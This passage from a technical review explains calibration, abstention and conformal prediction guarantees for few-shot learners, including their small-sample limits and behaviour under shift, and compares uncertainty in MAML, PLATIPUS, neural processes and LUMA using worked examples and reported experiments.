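| 0.99 on easy queries, 0.97 on hard ones | 0.78 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 0.80 on every query | 0.50 | none | 1.0 |
| 0.98 on easy queries, 0.62 on hard ones | 0.78 | 50 | 0.7 |

The first model ranks its cases well but is badly overconfident on the hard ones. The second is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish hard cases from easy ones, yet its loss is only a quarter of the first model's because it refers every case. Only the third model both ranks cases well and is well calibrated.

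Replacing 0.99 with 0.98 and 0.97 with 0.62 turns the first model into the third, but finding this correction requires labelled cases from the same task, and a few-shot user has hardly any. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, though choosing those thresholds well also requires labelled data.

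### Error against answer rate

When nobody has agreed on the costs, researchers often try every threshold and plot the results as a curve. The horizontal axis is the *answer rate*, the share of cases the model answers, and the vertical axis is the error rate among those cases. If a model ranks cases well, its curve starts low and rises to its error rate on all cases at the right-hand end. For the first and third models above, the error rate is 2% at an answer rate of 50%, and 20% at 100%. For the second model, it is about 20% at every answer rate, since the model can only choose cases at random.

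The first and third models have the same curve, although one has nearly six times the loss of the other. A good curve therefore shows that a useful threshold exists, but a threshold set from the reported confidence may still be in the wrong place.

Chow found that in an optimal system, the error rate can be calculated from how the abstention rate changes with the threshold. If lowering the threshold from 0.91 to 0.90 makes the system answer more queries, about 9.5% of the new answers will be wrong. Adding up the expected errors from each such step gives the total error rate without labels. This helps when labels are scarce, but it works only if the probabilities are correct. For the first model, the same calculation would give an error rate of 2%, when the true rate is 20%.

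A curve also describes only the data used to compute it. In the two-task example, the averaging model can answer up to 98% of queries without error before the shift, but only up to 60% after it. A hospital that had used the old curve to fix the answer rate at 98% would now get wrong answers on about 12% of the cases the model answered. If it had instead fixed the confidence threshold at 0.95, the model would refer 40% of cases and make no errors. Fixing the threshold is safer here because the averaging model's confidence drops on the disputed queries. Neither policy would help with the committed model.

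### Conformal prediction

Chow's rule needs a correct probability. *Conformal prediction* does without one by giving a set of labels for each query and guaranteeing how often the set contains the correct one. That frequency is its *coverage*. The common "split" version, which Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe, has five steps:

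1. Train a model, and keep n labelled examples from the task out of its training. These are the calibration examples.
2. Choose a score for how badly a label fits an input, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gives the label.
3. Calculate the score of the correct label for each calibration example, and sort the n scores.
4. For a target coverage c, multiply c by n + 1 and round up. The score with that rank, counting from the smallest, is the threshold.
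5. For each query, put every label whose score is at or below the threshold into the set.

Suppose nine lesion photographs give the scores 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. For a target of 80%, the rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.60, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.40. If the model gives "malignant" 0.90 on a new lesion, the set contains only that label. If it gives "malignant" 0.55 and "benign" 0.45, the set contains both.

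The guarantee assumes only that the calibration examples and the query are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally probable. The score of the query's correct label is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the correct label. A poor model therefore has the same coverage as a good one but needs larger sets.

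Exchangeability fails if the calibration photographs come from one clinic and the queries from another. It also fails if the model is tuned on its own calibration examples, which is tempting when there are only ten. *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that such tuning can make a medical image model's outputs on those examples differ from its outputs on new ones, so the guarantee no longer holds. An older and slower version, "full" conformal prediction, avoids this by refitting the model for each query with each candidate label in turn, so that it treats the query and the examples alike. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies this to three medical models on nine tasks and reports that the sets were up to 27% more efficient than the split version's, with the same data and coverage guarantee.

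A system can use the sets to decide when to abstain, answering if the set contains one label and referring the case if it contains several. But the coverage guarantee does not apply to the answers alone. Suppose a two-label task has 90% coverage, and half the sets contain both labels while the other half contain one. The sets with both labels always include the correct one, so all the errors are in the single-label sets, and 20% of the system's answers are wrong.

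### How many examples a guarantee needs

The threshold is one of the n calibration scores, so its rank cannot be higher than n. Step 4 therefore works only if c(n + 1) is at most n, or

c ≤ n/(n + 1)

Above this limit, the only way to guarantee the coverage is to include every possible label in every set. Five calibration examples support at most 83% coverage, and nine support at most 90%. A target of 95% needs 19 examples, and a target of 99% needs 99.

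Even within the limit, the coverage is an average over all the calibration sets that the task might have supplied. A clinic has only one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives the distribution of the true coverage for a single calibration set of n examples:

coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − k, k), where k is (n + 1)(1 − c) rounded down

At the limit k is 1, and the probability that the true coverage is below v is vⁿ. With 19 examples and a 95% target, the chance that the true coverage is below 90% is 0.9¹⁹, or 14%, so about one clinic in seven would have at least twice the error rate it had planned for. This risk is also 13% or 14% with 5, 9 or 99 examples at their own limits, so collecting more examples and raising the target to match does not reduce it. A clinic that wants to be 90% sure of at least 95% coverage from its own calibration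 set needs 45 examples, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.1.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured this spread on images of nine types of colon tissue. They trained one model on 10,000 images and calibrated it many times on different small sets, with a target coverage of 90%. With ten calibration images, 19% of the sets gave less than 85% coverage, close to the 20% the formula predicts. The shortfall disappeared only with 200 images. They argue that the usual guarantee is misleading in medicine because it applies to a hospital that recalibrates with new examples before each use, whereas a real hospital would calibrate once and then treat many patients. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) also finds the average guarantee uninformative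 when the calibration set is small, and changes how the threshold is chosen to allow for the spread.

### Borrowing calibration from other tasks

Few-shot learners already learn from other tasks, so they might also learn from them how to calibrate. In *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021) divide earlier tasks into training tasks and calibration tasks, and fit two models on the training tasks. The first scores how badly a label fits an input, for instance by the distance between a new image and the average of the images with that label. The second uses the few examples from a new task to predict the threshold that would give the target coverage.

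The predicted threshold will often be wrong, so they correct it on the calibration tasks, which have plenty of labelled data. They look for the smallest amount λ that, added to every predicted threshold, brings the coverage up to the target:

(F₁(Q₁ + λ) + … + F_m(Q_m + λ)) / (m + 1) ≥ c

Here m is the number of calibration tasks, Qᵢ is the predicted threshold for task i, and Fᵢ gives the share of task i's correct labels that score at or below a given value. The threshold for the new task is its predicted threshold plus λ. Since no Fᵢ can exceed 1, the left-hand side cannot exceed m/(m + 1). This is the same limit as before, but it now applies to the number of calibration tasks, so a 95% target needs at least 19 of them.

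The experiments tested the method on tasks with ten classes and 16 examples per class. The baseline was conformal prediction, which used the same learned scores but set its thresholds from the new task's own examples. Both methods calibrated each class separately. With 16 examples per class, the baseline could guarantee at most 16/17, or about 94%, coverage without including every label, so at a 95% target it had to include all ten labels every time.

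| Task | Target | Average set size, baseline | Average set size, borrowed calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 95% | 10.00 | 3.80 |
| Classifying images | 90% | 4.22 | 2.85 |
| Classifying relations in text | 95% | 10.00 | 1.65 |
| Classifying relations in text | 90% | 1.84 | 1.39 |

The method reached its target coverage in every row, but the gap at 95% is largely because the baseline hit its limit. A simple heuristic with no guarantee, which adds labels until their probabilities sum to 95%, needed 4.38 labels for images and 2.98 for text. The borrowed calibration still needed fewer, particularly for text.

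The guarantee from Fisch and colleagues assumes that the new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks, and it applies to average coverage over tasks. If nine tasks in ten have 100% coverage and the tenth has 50%, the average is 95%. A 95% guarantee therefore holds, even though the prediction sets for the tenth task omit the correct label half the time. Fisch and colleagues also prove that coverage on each separate task approaches the target as its number of examples grows, provided the threshold predictor converges to the right value, but a few-shot learner never has many examples.

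In *Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction*, Park, Cohen and Simeone (2022) sought a guarantee for every task. Their method, meta-XB, sets its threshold using only the new task's examples and uses earlier tasks to make the prediction sets smaller. With nine examples, it fits nine models, each leaving out a different example, and scores each example with the model that was not trained on it, so every example is used for both training and calibration. For a new query, each model scores every candidate label, and the method keeps each label's lowest score. At a 90% target, a label enters the set if that score is no higher than the highest score among the nine examples.

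That procedure is valid for any starting weights, as long as the order of the examples does not affect training. Meta-XB can therefore use the starting weights that gave the smallest sets on earlier tasks. If the earlier tasks are unlike the new one, the sets will be larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

In a simulation with five classes and nine examples, meta-XB needed about three labels per set after training on 100 tasks, compared with more than four for the same procedure without meta-learning. On a radio-signal task with two classes, the methods without meta-learning put both labels into every set, while meta-XB often needed only one. The method of Fisch and colleagues also gave small sets there, but it missed the target on individual tasks, and again on an image task with four examples. The benefit of meta-learning depended on having few examples. In the simulation,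 ordinary conformal methods gave smaller sets with about 80 or more examples. A set of three labels out of five is also not very informative. The targets of 90% with nine examples and 80% with four were the highest that the n/(n + 1) limit allows.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) took a third approach in *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*. They argue that a self-driving car's guarantee should hold in each new region, and a medical model's in each new group of patients. Their method finds a suitable threshold for each of several hundred calibration tasks, then picks one cautious enough for nearly all of them. In their experiments, they guaranteed an error rate below 10% for at least 90% of new tasks and context sets.

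One test used American health surveys to predict heart attacks, treating each state in each year as a task. In 2020, the test year, the method kept errors below the required 10% after ten examples from each new task. Neither a version of Fisch and colleagues' method nor pooling all the calibration data met that limit. The new task needs few labels because the calibration tasks supply many. The heart data had 250 calibration tasks with 3,000 examples each, and the image data had 500 with 2,500 each. Few hospitals have a collection this large for a rare disease.

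### What each guarantee averages over

| Method | The guarantee averages over | What can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Queries and calibration sets from one task | An unlucky calibration set, or one kind of query |
| Fisch and colleagues | Queries, context sets and tasks | A whole task |
| Park, Cohen and Simeone | Queries and context sets from one task | An unlucky context set, or one kind of query |
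| Park, Lee and colleagues | Queries only, for at least 90% of tasks and context sets | The other 10%, or one kind of query |

None of them covers each kind of query separately. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) cites proofs that, without assumptions about the data, exact coverage for every possible input is impossible unless the prediction sets are infinitely large on average. In an extreme example from Zhou and colleagues, a model that has memorized 90% of the cases it will meet can achieve 90% average coverage while being wrong on every new case.

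Task ambiguity produces the same pattern. Suppose the true task is B, but a model predicts labels for task A, and the two tasks disagree on 2% of inputs. Prediction sets containing only A's label have 98% coverage, which exceeds a 95% target, but they are wrong on every input where the tasks disagree.

### Conformal prediction under shift

When the share of disputed inputs rises from 2% to 40%, the coverage of those sets drops from 98% to 60%. The *total variation distance* between the distributions before and after the shift limits how large such a drop can be. It is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any event, which is 0.38 here if nothing else changes. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves, for its own application, that a shift of distance ρ lowers the guaranteed coverage by at most ρ. The 38-point drop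 in this example is the largest the bound allows. The bound is useful if the shift is known to be small, but a shift of 0.38 reduces a 95% guarantee to 57%.

If only the inputs have shifted, giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs can restore the guarantee. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that each weight is the ratio of the input's probability density after the shift to its density before. In the example, a disputed input has a weight of 0.40/0.02 = 20, and any other input has a weight of 0.60/0.98 = 0.61. With 19 calibration examples, none of them disputed, a disputed query carries 63% of the total weight. The calibration examples carry the other 37%, which is too little to set a threshold for a 95% target, so the method puts both labels into the set. This is the right response,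 but it requires knowing the ratio, and hence which inputs have become more common. The method also assumes that the rule for labelling inputs has not changed, so it does not help when the task itself is different.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) presents a method that needs less knowledge of the shift. It calibrates on unlabelled data from the new setting, using labels that the model guesses. On three standard image datasets, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. The theory allows the inputs for each label to shift only by a limited amount. Guessed labels are risky when the task is ambiguous, because a model that has inferred the wrong task will guess labels that fit that task.

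Zhou and colleagues instead use a small labelled sample from the new setting. They train an "audit model" on half of it to predict where the original model will be wrong, and use the other half to calibrate the sets. They assume nothing about the shift, since the calibration examples come from the new setting. They report better coverage on the difficult cases. But an even split of 20 labelled examples would leave ten for calibration, which support at most 91% coverage.

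### Bayesian and distribution-free methods

Conformal methods are *distribution-free*, meaning they assume exchangeability but nothing about the form of the data. Their advocates object mainly to the assumptions that Bayesian methods make. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, write that Bayesian predictors "rely on many unverifiable and/or incorrect assumptions to provide coverage". Fisch and colleagues add that the quality of Bayesian estimates depends on a suitable prior and on how closely a method approximates the posterior. The learner that was 99% sure of task A had an unsuitable prior, because it left out the true rule.

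Bayesians reply that a user wants to know about this query, given this context set, whereas a conformal guarantee averages over all the context sets that could have been drawn. A Bayesian learner can also use what it knows about tasks. If every task that fits its five examples gives a query the same label, the learner can justifiably be almost certain of that label, while a distribution-free guarantee from the same five examples reaches at most 83%. Fisch and colleagues also rely partly on this reasoning when they suggest that training on earlier tasks helps their threshold predictor by giving it a better prior.

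Bayesian and conformal methods can be combined. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using a Bayesian model's averaged prediction as the conformal score. Coverage then holds even if the prior is wrong, and if the prior is right, the sets are the best possible by Bayesian standards under certain technical assumptions. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) finds Bayesian models well suited to conformal prediction and extends the combination to hierarchical models, in which the data come in related groups. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) instead uses Bayesian tools to analyse how a black-box model will perform, without assuming a form for the data. However, conformalizing a Bayesian model brings back the n/(n + 1) limit, because the threshold again comes from n calibration scores. A user who has five examples and wants 95% coverage therefore has to trust a prior or draw on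 other tasks.

### Checking calibration locally

A clinic could try to settle the matter by testing the model on its own patients. If the model is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy on 20 cases is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) = 0.09

or 9 points. A result of 16 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Calibration is harder still to measure, because it requires the accuracy at each level of confidence. Splitting the 20 cases into five groups of four raises the standard error to 20 points in each group.

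A small test can expose gross overconfidence. If a model reports 97% confidence on each of 20 cases but is right only 80% of the time, it has a 93% chance of making at least two errors, compared with 12% if its confidence is accurate. Smaller gaps are very hard to detect. A model with 95% accuracy has a 74% chance of making at most one error in 20 cases, and a model with 90% accuracy still has a 39% chance. To reduce the standard error at 90% accuracy to 2.5 points, the clinic would need 144 labelled cases.

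A small random test also easily misses the inputs on which the tasks disagree. If two tasks disagree on 2% of inputs, a random sample of 20 cases will include none of those inputs 67% of the time. Twenty labels may be more than the whole context set contains, so the clinic would have to choose between testing the model with them and adding them to the context set.

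## Controlled experiments with meta-learned models

Researchers who write the tasks themselves know which rules fit a context set, so they can count how many of those rules a model finds. A clinic cannot check for overlooked tasks this way because it cannot list every task that fits its ten photographs. Researchers can also test a model on a kind of task missing from its training data and see whether its uncertainty rises. To keep this control, they mostly use simple tasks, such as fitting a curve through five points or recognising hats in photographs.

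### MAML gives one answer

MAML's gradient steps start from fixed weights and involve no randomness, so the same context set always produces the same adapted weights. Finn and colleagues point out that these steps find the exact most probable weights when the prior and likelihood are both Gaussian, and only approximate them otherwise.

A classifier with two weights, s for shape and c for colour, shows how MAML handles an ambiguous query. Its score is the sum of a shape term, which is s for a square and −s for a circle, and a colour term, which is c for red and −c for blue. It gives label 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−score). The context set contains red squares with label 1 and blue circles with label 0. Shape and colour always agree in these examples, so every gradient step adds the same amount to s and c. The score of a blue square, s − c, therefore never changes.

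If training has left the starting weights at s = 3 and c = 0, the classifier assigns label 1 to a blue square with 95% confidence. That confidence comes entirely from the training tasks, so it is the same whether the context set has two examples or two thousand.

MAML need not be overconfident here. If half the training tasks sort by shape and half by colour, the outer loop will bring s and c together until the blue square gets 50%, which is the correct averaged prediction. But one set of weights cannot represent how the answers to different queries depend on each other. If the task is shape, a blue square has label 1 and a red circle has label 0, and if it is colour, the labels are swapped. Predicting 50% for each object omits the fact that their labels must differ.

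### PLATIPUS samples its starting weights

PLATIPUS, the method that Finn and colleagues proposed, replaces the single starting point with a normal distribution that has a learned mean μ and a learned variance σ² for each weight. It adapts to a new task in four steps:

1. Take a gradient step from μ on the context set, which gives a centre better suited to the task.
2. Draw starting weights θ at random around this centre, with variance σ².
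3. Take MAML's gradient steps from θ on the same context set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough models.

In the two-weight example, some draws have s above c and others have c above s, so some models sort the blue square by shape and others by colour. Training on one blue square with label 1 reduces this disagreement. Two gradient steps of size 1 on that square would move s − c from −2 to about +0.9 in one model and from +2 to about +2.4 in another, so both would sort by shape.

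Training has to encourage variety, because MAML's loss does not reward it. The query labels are available during training, so PLATIPUS draws its starting weights from a second distribution, q, centred on a gradient step that uses the queries. It adapts the draw to the context set and then minimizes

loss = error on the queries + β · KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the distribution that PLATIPUS can compute from the context set alone, and β sets the strength of the penalty. When a context set fits several tasks, the starting weights that suit the query labels depend on which task is the actual one. The penalty stays low in every case only if p is wide enough to cover all of these weights.

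The variance σ² is the same for every context set. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that this is a crude estimate, which may work less well when some tasks are more ambiguous than others. This is likely in a clinic, where one set of ten photographs may identify the task while another fits several tasks. The gradient steps can still move the sampled models closer together, as they did in the two-weight example, but only as far as a few steps allow.

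### Three explanations for the same faces

The best-known test of PLATIPUS uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with attributes such as wearing a hat. For each training task, Finn and colleagues chose two attributes at random. The positive examples had both, and the negative examples had neither. At test time, each context set had five negatives and five positives that shared three attributes. If the five positives all wear hats, smile and have dark hair, then "hat and smile", "hat and dark hair" and "smile and dark hair" fit equally well.

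Finn and colleagues sampled models for each context set, matched each model to the attribute pair it fitted best, and counted the pairs matched to at least one model.

| | Pairs found, out of 3 | Accuracy | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1.00 | 89.0% | 0.73 |
| MAML with added noise | 1.89 | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| PLATIPUS, β = 0.05 | 1.59 | 88.3% | 0.67 |
| PLATIPUS, β = 0.15 | 1.94 | 87.8% | 0.56 |

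MAML could find only one pair because it produces one model. Noisy MAML is a more informative comparison because it adds random noise to the gradient steps but does not learn how to distribute it. It found almost as many pairs as the better version of PLATIPUS, with the difference within the margins of error, but its accuracy was 3.5 points lower and its log loss was higher. Learning the noise distribution therefore improved the sampled models without making them much more varied.

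The accuracy figures are favorable to every method because each model is scored on the pair it fits best. MAML's 89% therefore applies only to a user who wants that pair. A user who wants another pair will see more errors, for instance on a smiling face with a hat and fair hair, which is positive for only one of the three pairs.

The log loss covers all three tasks. If Finn and colleagues averaged it per image and used natural logarithms, a model that always answered 50% would score 0.69. MAML's 0.73 is slightly worse than that, despite its high accuracy on its chosen pair. PLATIPUS's 0.56 is the best evidence in this experiment that sampling improves the probabilities, since log loss penalizes confident errors heavily. But better accuracy or better calibration can lower log loss, and the experiment does not separate the two.

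A pair also counts as found if a single model matches it, so we cannot tell from the count whether the models occur in the right proportions. If the three pairs are equally likely, ten models drawn in the right proportions would find 3 × (1 − (2/3)¹⁰) = 2.95 of them on average, three models would find 2.11, and two would find 1.67. Unless Finn and colleagues drew only two or three models per context set, PLATIPUS was producing models for some pairs much more often than for others. A system that relied on disagreement between the models would then miss some of the images on which the three tasks disagree.

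### Attempts by other groups

Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with their method, ST-MAML, which represents the task as a short random vector whose distribution depends on the context set. Each draw of the vector adjusts the starting weights of the network's last part and adds features to its inputs. On average, MAML found 1.00 pairs per context set at 77.9% accuracy, and ST-MAML found 1.13 at 79.7%. ST-MAML therefore found only one pair for at least 87% of the context sets.

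This is a weak check on the original result. Wang and colleagues did not run PLATIPUS, and their MAML was 11 points less accurate than Finn and colleagues' version, though its log loss was lower, at 0.45. The two groups must have differed in their training, choice of attributes or scoring, so their numbers are not comparable. The second test does show that a method can be random by design and still nearly always settle on one explanation.

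*Connecting Context-specific Adaptation in Humans to Meta-learning* (2020) made the problem harder by providing one positive and one negative example per task. MAML's accuracy was low. Networks that also received a vector specifying the two relevant attributes did better, as expected, since two photographs cannot identify the rule. In practice, the user would have to supply that vector.

### Curves and the choice of the next example

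In another experiment by Finn and colleagues, half the tasks were sine waves and half were straight lines, and each context set had five noisy points. MAML drew one curve through the points. PLATIPUS drew ten, all recognisably lines or waves, which spread out in regions without data. The ten curves moved closer together as the number of points grew, although PLATIPUS had trained only on sets of five. The evidence is limited to plots of selected tasks, which show that PLATIPUS can represent both families but not how often it does so in the right proportions.

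In one experiment, each task was to separate points inside a hidden circle from points outside it. The context set was a single point inside the circle, which gives little information about the circle's size or position. PLATIPUS produced circles of many sizes and positions, while MAML produced one of average size. An average circle is a sensible compromise, but it is too large for some tasks and too small for others, and MAML's output doesn't indicate which.

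A learner that can tell where its candidate tasks disagree can also choose which inputs someone will label, which is called *active learning*. If two tasks disagree on 2% of inputs, a person labelling random inputs will need 50 labels on average to reach one that separates the tasks, whereas a learner that represents both tasks can choose such an input and needs only one label.

Finn and colleagues tested this on the lines and waves. They gave each model five points from a narrow part of the range and let it choose up to five more. PLATIPUS always chose the input where its sampled curves varied most. MAML has no measure of its own uncertainty, so it chose at random. PLATIPUS's error fell much faster, especially over the first three added points.

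The test changed both the model and the rule for choosing points, so it cannot show which one mattered. Testing PLATIPUS with random points would have separated the two effects. Testing MAML with evenly spaced points would also have been useful, because when the first five points are bunched together, almost any rule that picks points elsewhere will help.

### Bayesian MAML and its mixed record

Yoon, Kim and colleagues proposed Bayesian MAML in 2018. It adapts several networks together using Stein variational gradient descent. Each network follows a weighted average of all the networks' gradients, in which the networks most similar to it count most. A second term pushes networks apart when their weights become too similar, because otherwise they could all end up with the same answer.

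Two groups later used Bayesian MAML as a baseline and got opposite results. Wang and colleagues drew tasks from six families of functions, with ten examples per task, and Bayesian MAML had a lower mean squared error than MAML (1.65 versus 2.29). In Park and colleagues' work on LUMA, which used five examples, Bayesian MAML had roughly twice MAML's error, both on sine waves alone (0.43 versus 0.22) and on sine waves with lines (1.00 versus 0.53). Neither result settles how well Bayesian MAML works, because the tasks differed and the groups may have put different amounts of effort into tuning a rival method.

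The six-family test also included Multimodal MAML, a deterministic method that infers which family a task comes from and adjusts its starting weights to suit. Its error was 0.52, less than a third of Bayesian MAML's. ST-MAML's was 0.37. Suitable starting weights for each family mattered more for average error than having several answers. But average error is a poor measure of how the method performs when it infers the wrong family.

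### Neural processes compress the context set

Go and Yun give the formula by which a neural process summarizes its context set. An encoder network h turns each example into a list of numbers, and the model averages these lists into one representation of the task:

r = (1/n) · [h(x₁, y₁) + … + h(xₙ, yₙ)]

A second network, the decoder, takes r and a query x and outputs a mean and a spread. This simplest version is called the *conditional neural process*, or CNP.

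Because the representation r is an average, it stays the same if someone measures every point in the context set a second time and gets the same labels. The model's confidence also stays the same, although a Bayesian learner that allowed for noise would become more certain.

The output can also misrepresent an ambiguous task. If a sine wave and a line fit equally well and predict +3 and −3 at some query, the best single normal distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. It gives a 26% probability to values between −1 and 1, although neither function predicts a value in that range. Users can correctly infer from the wide spread that the prediction is uncertain, but not that there are only two possibilities.

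The full neural process adds a random vector z. The encoder computes a mean and a variance for z from the context set, and each draw of z should produce a different plausible function. But the decoder may hardly use z. When Go and Yun trained neural processes on smooth random functions, the decoder's weights showed that it relied mostly on r. Different draws would then produce almost identical functions, and the model would appear certain only because of a fault in training.

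To fix this, Go and Yun average r over all the tasks in a training batch, so that it can carry only what those tasks have in common. Information that distinguishes the tasks then has to pass through z. Their method, MAHA, clusters the tasks using these representations and trains a separate model for each cluster.

An image-completion test by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of how much the random vector z helps. Each task was to fill in a 784-pixel picture from 40 of its pixels, using pictures from three datasets. The log loss (lower is better) was 0.358 for the CNP, which lacks z, and 0.302 for the full neural process, which has it. ST-MAML reached 0.268, but a version of it without randomness reached 0.272, so most of its lead over the neural processes came from something other than sampling.

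### LUMA turns a network into a Gaussian process

LUMA starts from a neural network f with weights θ₀ and replaces it with a linear approximation. For weights θ close to θ₀,

f(θ, x) − f(θ₀, x) ≈ J(x)(θ − θ₀)

J(x) lists how fast the output for x changes when each weight changes. LUMA uses these rates as the features of a linear model and assumes that the weight changes θ − θ₀ follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. A linear combination of jointly normal variables is also normal, so the labels Y for a set of inputs X have the distribution

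Y ~ N( J(X)μ, J(X) Σ J(X)ᵀ + σ²I )

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. This is the *prior predictive distribution*, which describes the labels that a familiar task could produce before the learner has seen any of them. Park and colleagues train θ₀, μ and Σ to give the training tasks' labels a high likelihood. For a new task, this distribution supplies the mean and covariance in LUMA's score for unfamiliar context sets, −ln p(D).

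A task family with one weight is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose every task is a line through the origin, the slopes have mean 0 and variance 1, and the label noise has standard deviation 0.5. The context set has two inputs, 1 and 2.

| | Labels 1 and 2 | Labels 1 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| −ln p(D) | 2.45 | 8.55 |
| Estimated slope | 0.95 | −0.57 |
| Standard deviation of the slope | 0.22 | 0.22 |

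Each label is within one standard deviation of 0, so none is unusual on its own. But no line through the origin comes close to both 1 and −2, which the covariance in the formula captures. The last row shows why this check is necessary. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, the uncertainty after adaptation depends on the inputs and not on the labels, so the uncertainty about the slope is no higher when no slope fits.

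A network with a million weights would need a covariance matrix with a trillion entries, so LUMA keeps the variance in only a few directions. Park and colleagues used 10 for the curves and 100 for the images. These are the directions in which changing the weights affects the predictions most across the training tasks. Choosing directions at random worked for small networks, but on images it gave larger errors than MAML.

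LUMA's mixture for several families of tasks has a separate μ and Σ for each family and averages the likelihoods:

p(D) = [p₁(D) + … + p_m(D)] / m

A context set then counts as unfamiliar only if its likelihood is low under every family. But LUMA predicts using only the family with the highest likelihood. If the odds between a line and a sine wave are 7 to 3, it predicts as though the line were certain. Park and colleagues present this as a simplification of the exact calculation, which would keep both families with their weights. LUMA can therefore flag a task that belongs to no known family, but when two known families fit, it commits to one, as MAML does.

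### Detecting an unfamiliar task from five examples

Park and colleagues tested whether each method could distinguish unfamiliar tasks from familiar ones using only the context set. In the first version, the training tasks were all sine waves, and the unfamiliar tasks were lines and quadratic curves. In the second, the training tasks included both sine waves and lines, so only the quadratic curves were unfamiliar. An AUC of 1 means that every unfamiliar task scored as less familiar than every familiar one.

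| | One family, 5 examples | One family, 10 examples | Two families, 5 examples | Two families, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Conditional neural process | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| Transformer neural process | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.522 | 0.534 |
| PLATIPUS | 0.820 | 0.944 | 0.668 | 0.836 |
| Bayesian MAML | 0.671 | 0.847 | 0.528 | 0.579 |
| Deep kernel transfer | 0.253 | 0.471 | 0.195 | 0.423 |

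The CNP matched LUMA when trained on one family but did no better than chance when trained on two. Park and colleagues attribute this to its single representation. Suppose, for illustration, that the representation is one number, with lines near −1, sine waves near +1 and quadratics near 0. If the model was trained only on sine waves, a quadratic stands out because it is far from +1. If it was trained on both lines and sine waves and measures the distance from their overall average, which is 0, a quadratic looks more typical than any training task. Measuring the distance to the nearest family would solve the problem, but the model would need information that there are two families, which LUMA's mixture has because it learns them separately.

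The CNP predicted lines and waves fairly well, with an error of 0.14 compared with MAML's 0.53, so its representation must have distinguished the two families. But it had no measure of how common each kind of representation was in training. The explanation may also be incomplete, because the transformer version failed almost as badly even though its queries can attend to individual examples rather than depend on one average.

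The scores may also have contributed. Park and colleagues do not specify how they computed familiarity from the neural processes' outputs. A neural process can predict each label in the context set from the earlier ones, and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the observed labels gives a likelihood much like LUMA's. Until someone tests that score, it is unclear whether neural processes cannot detect the quadratics or Park and colleagues used an unsuitable score.

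*Deep kernel transfer* (DKT) uses a neural network to turn inputs into features, then fits a Gaussian process to them. Its AUC of 0.195 is much worse than guessing, because it rated the quadratics as more familiar than the training tasks about 80% of the time. Reversing its ranking would have given an AUC of 0.805, higher than PLATIPUS's. Park and colleagues suggest that DKT's uncertainty is poorly suited to judging whole tasks because it concerns individual inputs.

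LUMA's near-perfect scores come from an easy test in which the types of task differed by a constant height, as real tasks seldom do. Every line passed through the origin, every sine wave oscillated around a height of 1, and every quadratic had its turning point at a height of 0.5. The label noise had a standard deviation of only 0.05, a tenth of the gap between neighboring heights, and LUMA was given this value.

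A change in the noise alone could cause false alarms. Suppose the tasks are lines through the origin, and a learner with five examples sets its alarm to go off for 1% of familiar tasks. If the standard deviation of the label noise then doubles, the alarm will go off for nearly half of them, although each task is still a line through the origin. AUC measures only ranking, so it would not reveal this problem if the test used the old noise level.

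### Accuracy on images, and the missing calibration test

LUMA also had the lowest errors on the curves. With five examples and two families, its mean squared error was 0.0024. A version with a single Gaussian process for both families scored 0.045, still better than the CNP. The gap between LUMA and the CNP was largest with only ten training tasks, when LUMA's error on sine waves was 0.02 and the CNP's was 1.98. With unlimited tasks, the CNP's error was 0.05.

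The image task was to work out how far an object had turned, given other pictures of the same object with known angles. These are the average errors in degrees:

| | 5 examples | 10 examples | 15 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMA | 18.9 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Deep kernel transfer | 21.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Conditional neural process | 22.3 | 19.7 | 21.0 |
| Transformer neural process | 88.7 | 89.8 | 90.0 |

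With five examples, LUMA's lead over DKT was within the margins of error. With ten, DKT's error was about half of LUMA's, and with 15 it was about a third. DKT, a simpler method, was the worst in the detection test, so a developer could not have chosen the better detector from accuracy on images.

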